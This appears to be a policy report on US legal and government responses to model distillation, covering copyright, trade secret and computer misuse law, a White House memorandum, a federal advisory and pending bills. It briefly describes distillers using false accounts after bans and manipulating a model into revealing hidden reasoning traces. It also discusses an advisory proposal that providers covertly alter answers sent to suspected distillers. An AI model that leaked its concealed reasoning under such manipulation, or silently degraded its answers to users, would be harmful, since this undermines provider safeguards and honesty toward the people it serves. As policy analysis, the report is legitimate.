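A copyright claim requires an original work, ownership of the rights in it, and copying without a valid excuse. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture made by a computer program, a federal appeals court confirmed that American copyright law requires a human author. An answer that Claude writes by itself therefore probably has no copyright. If a customer contributes enough of the wording for copyright to apply, the author is the customer, not Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic have also used standard terms that give customers whatever rights the company has in the output.

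Even if an answer were copyrighted, the copyright would cover its wording and not the method it describes. A student model that learns to solve equations from such answers, and then explains the solutions in different words, uses the part that copyright doesn't protect.

Providers would also have to argue against their own position in other lawsuits. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train Claude was fair use, which legally permits some unlicensed copying, although its collection of pirated copies was not. If training on an author's book is fair use, it is hard to argue that training on Claude's answers isn't. Another judge rejected a fair use defence that year from Ross Intelligence, which had used a competitor's summaries of court decisions to build a legal search tool, and Ross appealed. But lawyers wrote those summaries, so the ruling is of little help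 to a company whose text is machine-generated.

### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner must also show that someone acquired, used or disclosed it improperly. The act expressly permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to find out how it works. A provider that sells model outputs to the public would struggle to show that those outputs are secret, and someone who trains a model on them can argue that this is reverse engineering.

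The way the distiller got the answers could weaken that defence. The act treats misrepresentation as improper, which might cover opening accounts under false names. The number of answers collected can matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), competitors used a bot to collect millions of life insurance quotes from a website where anyone could request one. The appeals court held that the public's access to single quotes did not settle whether taking so many was improper. However, those quotes came from a secret table that the bot could copy piece by piece, whereas a student trained on a model's answers never obtains the model's weights.

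A provider has a stronger claim over reasoning it hides. If it encrypts a reasoning trace and someone manipulates the model into revealing it, the provider can point out that it made a reasonable effort to keep the trace secret and that the person deliberately got around it. Showing only summaries therefore has some legal value, even where an attacker can expand them into useful training data. A provider that publishes full traces gives up this claim.

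### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court ruled that this did not break the act, because an improper purpose doesn't make permitted access unauthorised. By the same reasoning, a paying customer who trains a student model on Claude's answers breaks a contract but probably doesn't commit this offence.

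A customer who comes back after a ban is in a weaker legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that a company had acted without authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when it kept taking data from Facebook after being told in a letter to stop. The operators who replaced their banned Claude accounts with new ones did something similar. But a company that only buys transcripts never accesses the provider's computers, so the Act is even less useful against it than a contract claim.

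### The White House memorandum

The White House apparently also considers the computer misuse and trade secret acts inadequate against large-scale extraction, a view that a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), attributes to a White House memorandum. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued the memorandum, National Science and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), on April 23, 2026. In it, he accuses foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes his warning that companies relying on distillation should have "little confidence" in their models as defences improve.

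According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum promises that the government will tell American AI companies about foreign campaigns, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. None of this imposes a penalty. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, compares the memorandum to the ineffective steps the United States took during two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft, and complains that it doesn't mention chip exports.

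Coordination among providers could still help, because an attacker banned by one can move to another. But Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from April that AI companies were sharing little information about distillation because they were unsure what competition law allowed. Just Security recommends that the government issue guidance like its 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which it told companies that antitrust law should not stop them from sharing information about threats.

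### The advisory of September 8

Joint advisory AA26-251A from the NSA, CISA and the FBI is more specific, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (Z.AI). The agencies also accuse these companies of acting "likely with Chinese government awareness", although SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they give no direct evidence of state direction.

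The agencies ask providers to look for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription, new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. They also want providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to share what they find, but don't say who should organise this or what legal protection the participants would have.

The agencies' most controversial recommendation is that providers alter the answers they send to suspected distillers without telling them. A provider could reduce the depth of the reasoning, give a different but correct solution, or vary the style. The agencies argue that a distiller who knew about the change would find a way around it. They recommend that providers tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about it.

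Three months earlier, Anthropic had made its hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5 visible after users objected to a similar practice. The agencies' version is narrower because it depends on signs of distillation, not just the subject of a request, but it has the same weakness. A provider can inform an evaluator only if it knows that the account belongs to one, and SecureWorld notes that a benchmarking project or a large business customer can look like a distiller. Some of the suggested changes would also do little harm to a student model, since an attacker can still train on a different correct solution.

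### Bills before Congress

The advisory creates no legal duties, and the most direct proposal for sanctions was still a bill in the autumn. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $35 million through 2031. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it.

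According to Just Security, the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign organisations that extract capabilities from American models and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The executive branch would publish a list of the attackers. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to an organisation. The president could also freeze their property in the United States, but wouldn't have to. Just Security defends this discretion because it leaves the government something to bargain with. The Entity List already exists, but *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that as of October the government had not used it against Chinese model companies over distillation.

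Critics of the bill, whose arguments 何 summarises, object that its definition of extraction relies too heavily on breach of the terms of service. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so a provider could widen the reach of federal sanctions by changing its own terms. The critics would require deliberate account fraud together with systematic extraction. That test is much clearer and would cover a company that opened thousands of false accounts, but it would miss a company that bought its transcripts, unless the law also covered people who knowingly buy from a fraudulent network.

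The critics also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company on the list. That seems a reasonable condition, since most of the public evidence so far comes from providers that compete with the companies they accuse.

In October, Representatives Harrigan and Whitesides proposed a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that has helped open models develop.

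### Is distillation wrong?

Uren reports that China's embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander". But in private meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told American officials that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, though they made no concrete commitments. AsiaOne adds that Chinese policy documents encourage distillation but contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

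Distillation is a standard technique, as the American agencies accept in their advisory. In a public 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. A law against training on another company's outputs would treat these researchers like the operators of a secret account network. It could also have stopped academic projects such as Alpaca, which gave researchers a cheap model they could study and modify.

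Another argument concerns competition. A provider's terms forbid customers to use its product to compete with it, so as more companies use AI for most of their programming, more will find it hard to build a rival model without breaking those terms. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the American companies are themselves being sued by artists, authors and media organisations over their training material. Those lawsuits make it harder for the companies to argue that learning from someone else's work without permission is theft, though this doesn't excuse using false identities or stolen cards.

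The best argument for the providers is about investment. Harrigan worries that Chinese companies can stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10% of the cost, which would leave American companies paying for research that benefits their competitors. Sources disagree about how far this is happening. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and data. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how much any particular Chinese company depends on distillation.

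Fraud is easier to condemn than training on outputs. Someone who opens accounts under false names after a ban has deceived the provider, whatever they do with the answers. Whether an openly identified customer should be free to train on answers it paid for is a question of competition policy, which a law aimed at theft is poorly suited to settle.

### Who is within reach

A lawsuit would be a serious threat to an American start-up that trained on Claude's answers under its own name, because it has accepted the terms, it has assets a court can seize, and its investors and customers would hear about the case. A Chinese company with no American assets can ignore the judgment, and an anonymous reseller can abandon the account.

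A government can still make the finished model harder to sell. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would stop the Department of Defense from buying or using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Zhou reports that it would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, for instance by distillation. Such a ban doesn't require proof that any of these models learned from Claude, so it also doesn't reward a company that stops distilling.

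Broader sanctions would also burden people who had no part in the distillation. Just Security warns that cloud companies would have to screen customers for links to listed organisations, and notes that American firms have built products on Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Sanctions would leave those firms unsure what they could keep using, but would not delete existing copies of the weights.

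Sanctions also cannot stop an attacker from cleaning saved answers, which takes only a small model. Training a large student takes far more computing power, which a government can restrict. Since November 19, an American rule has required licences that limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Zhipu's next large model, with about 3 trillion weights, was already late, partly because of providers' safeguards against distillation, and the rule could delay it into 2027. The rule also applies to Chinese companies that have never trained on an American model's answers.
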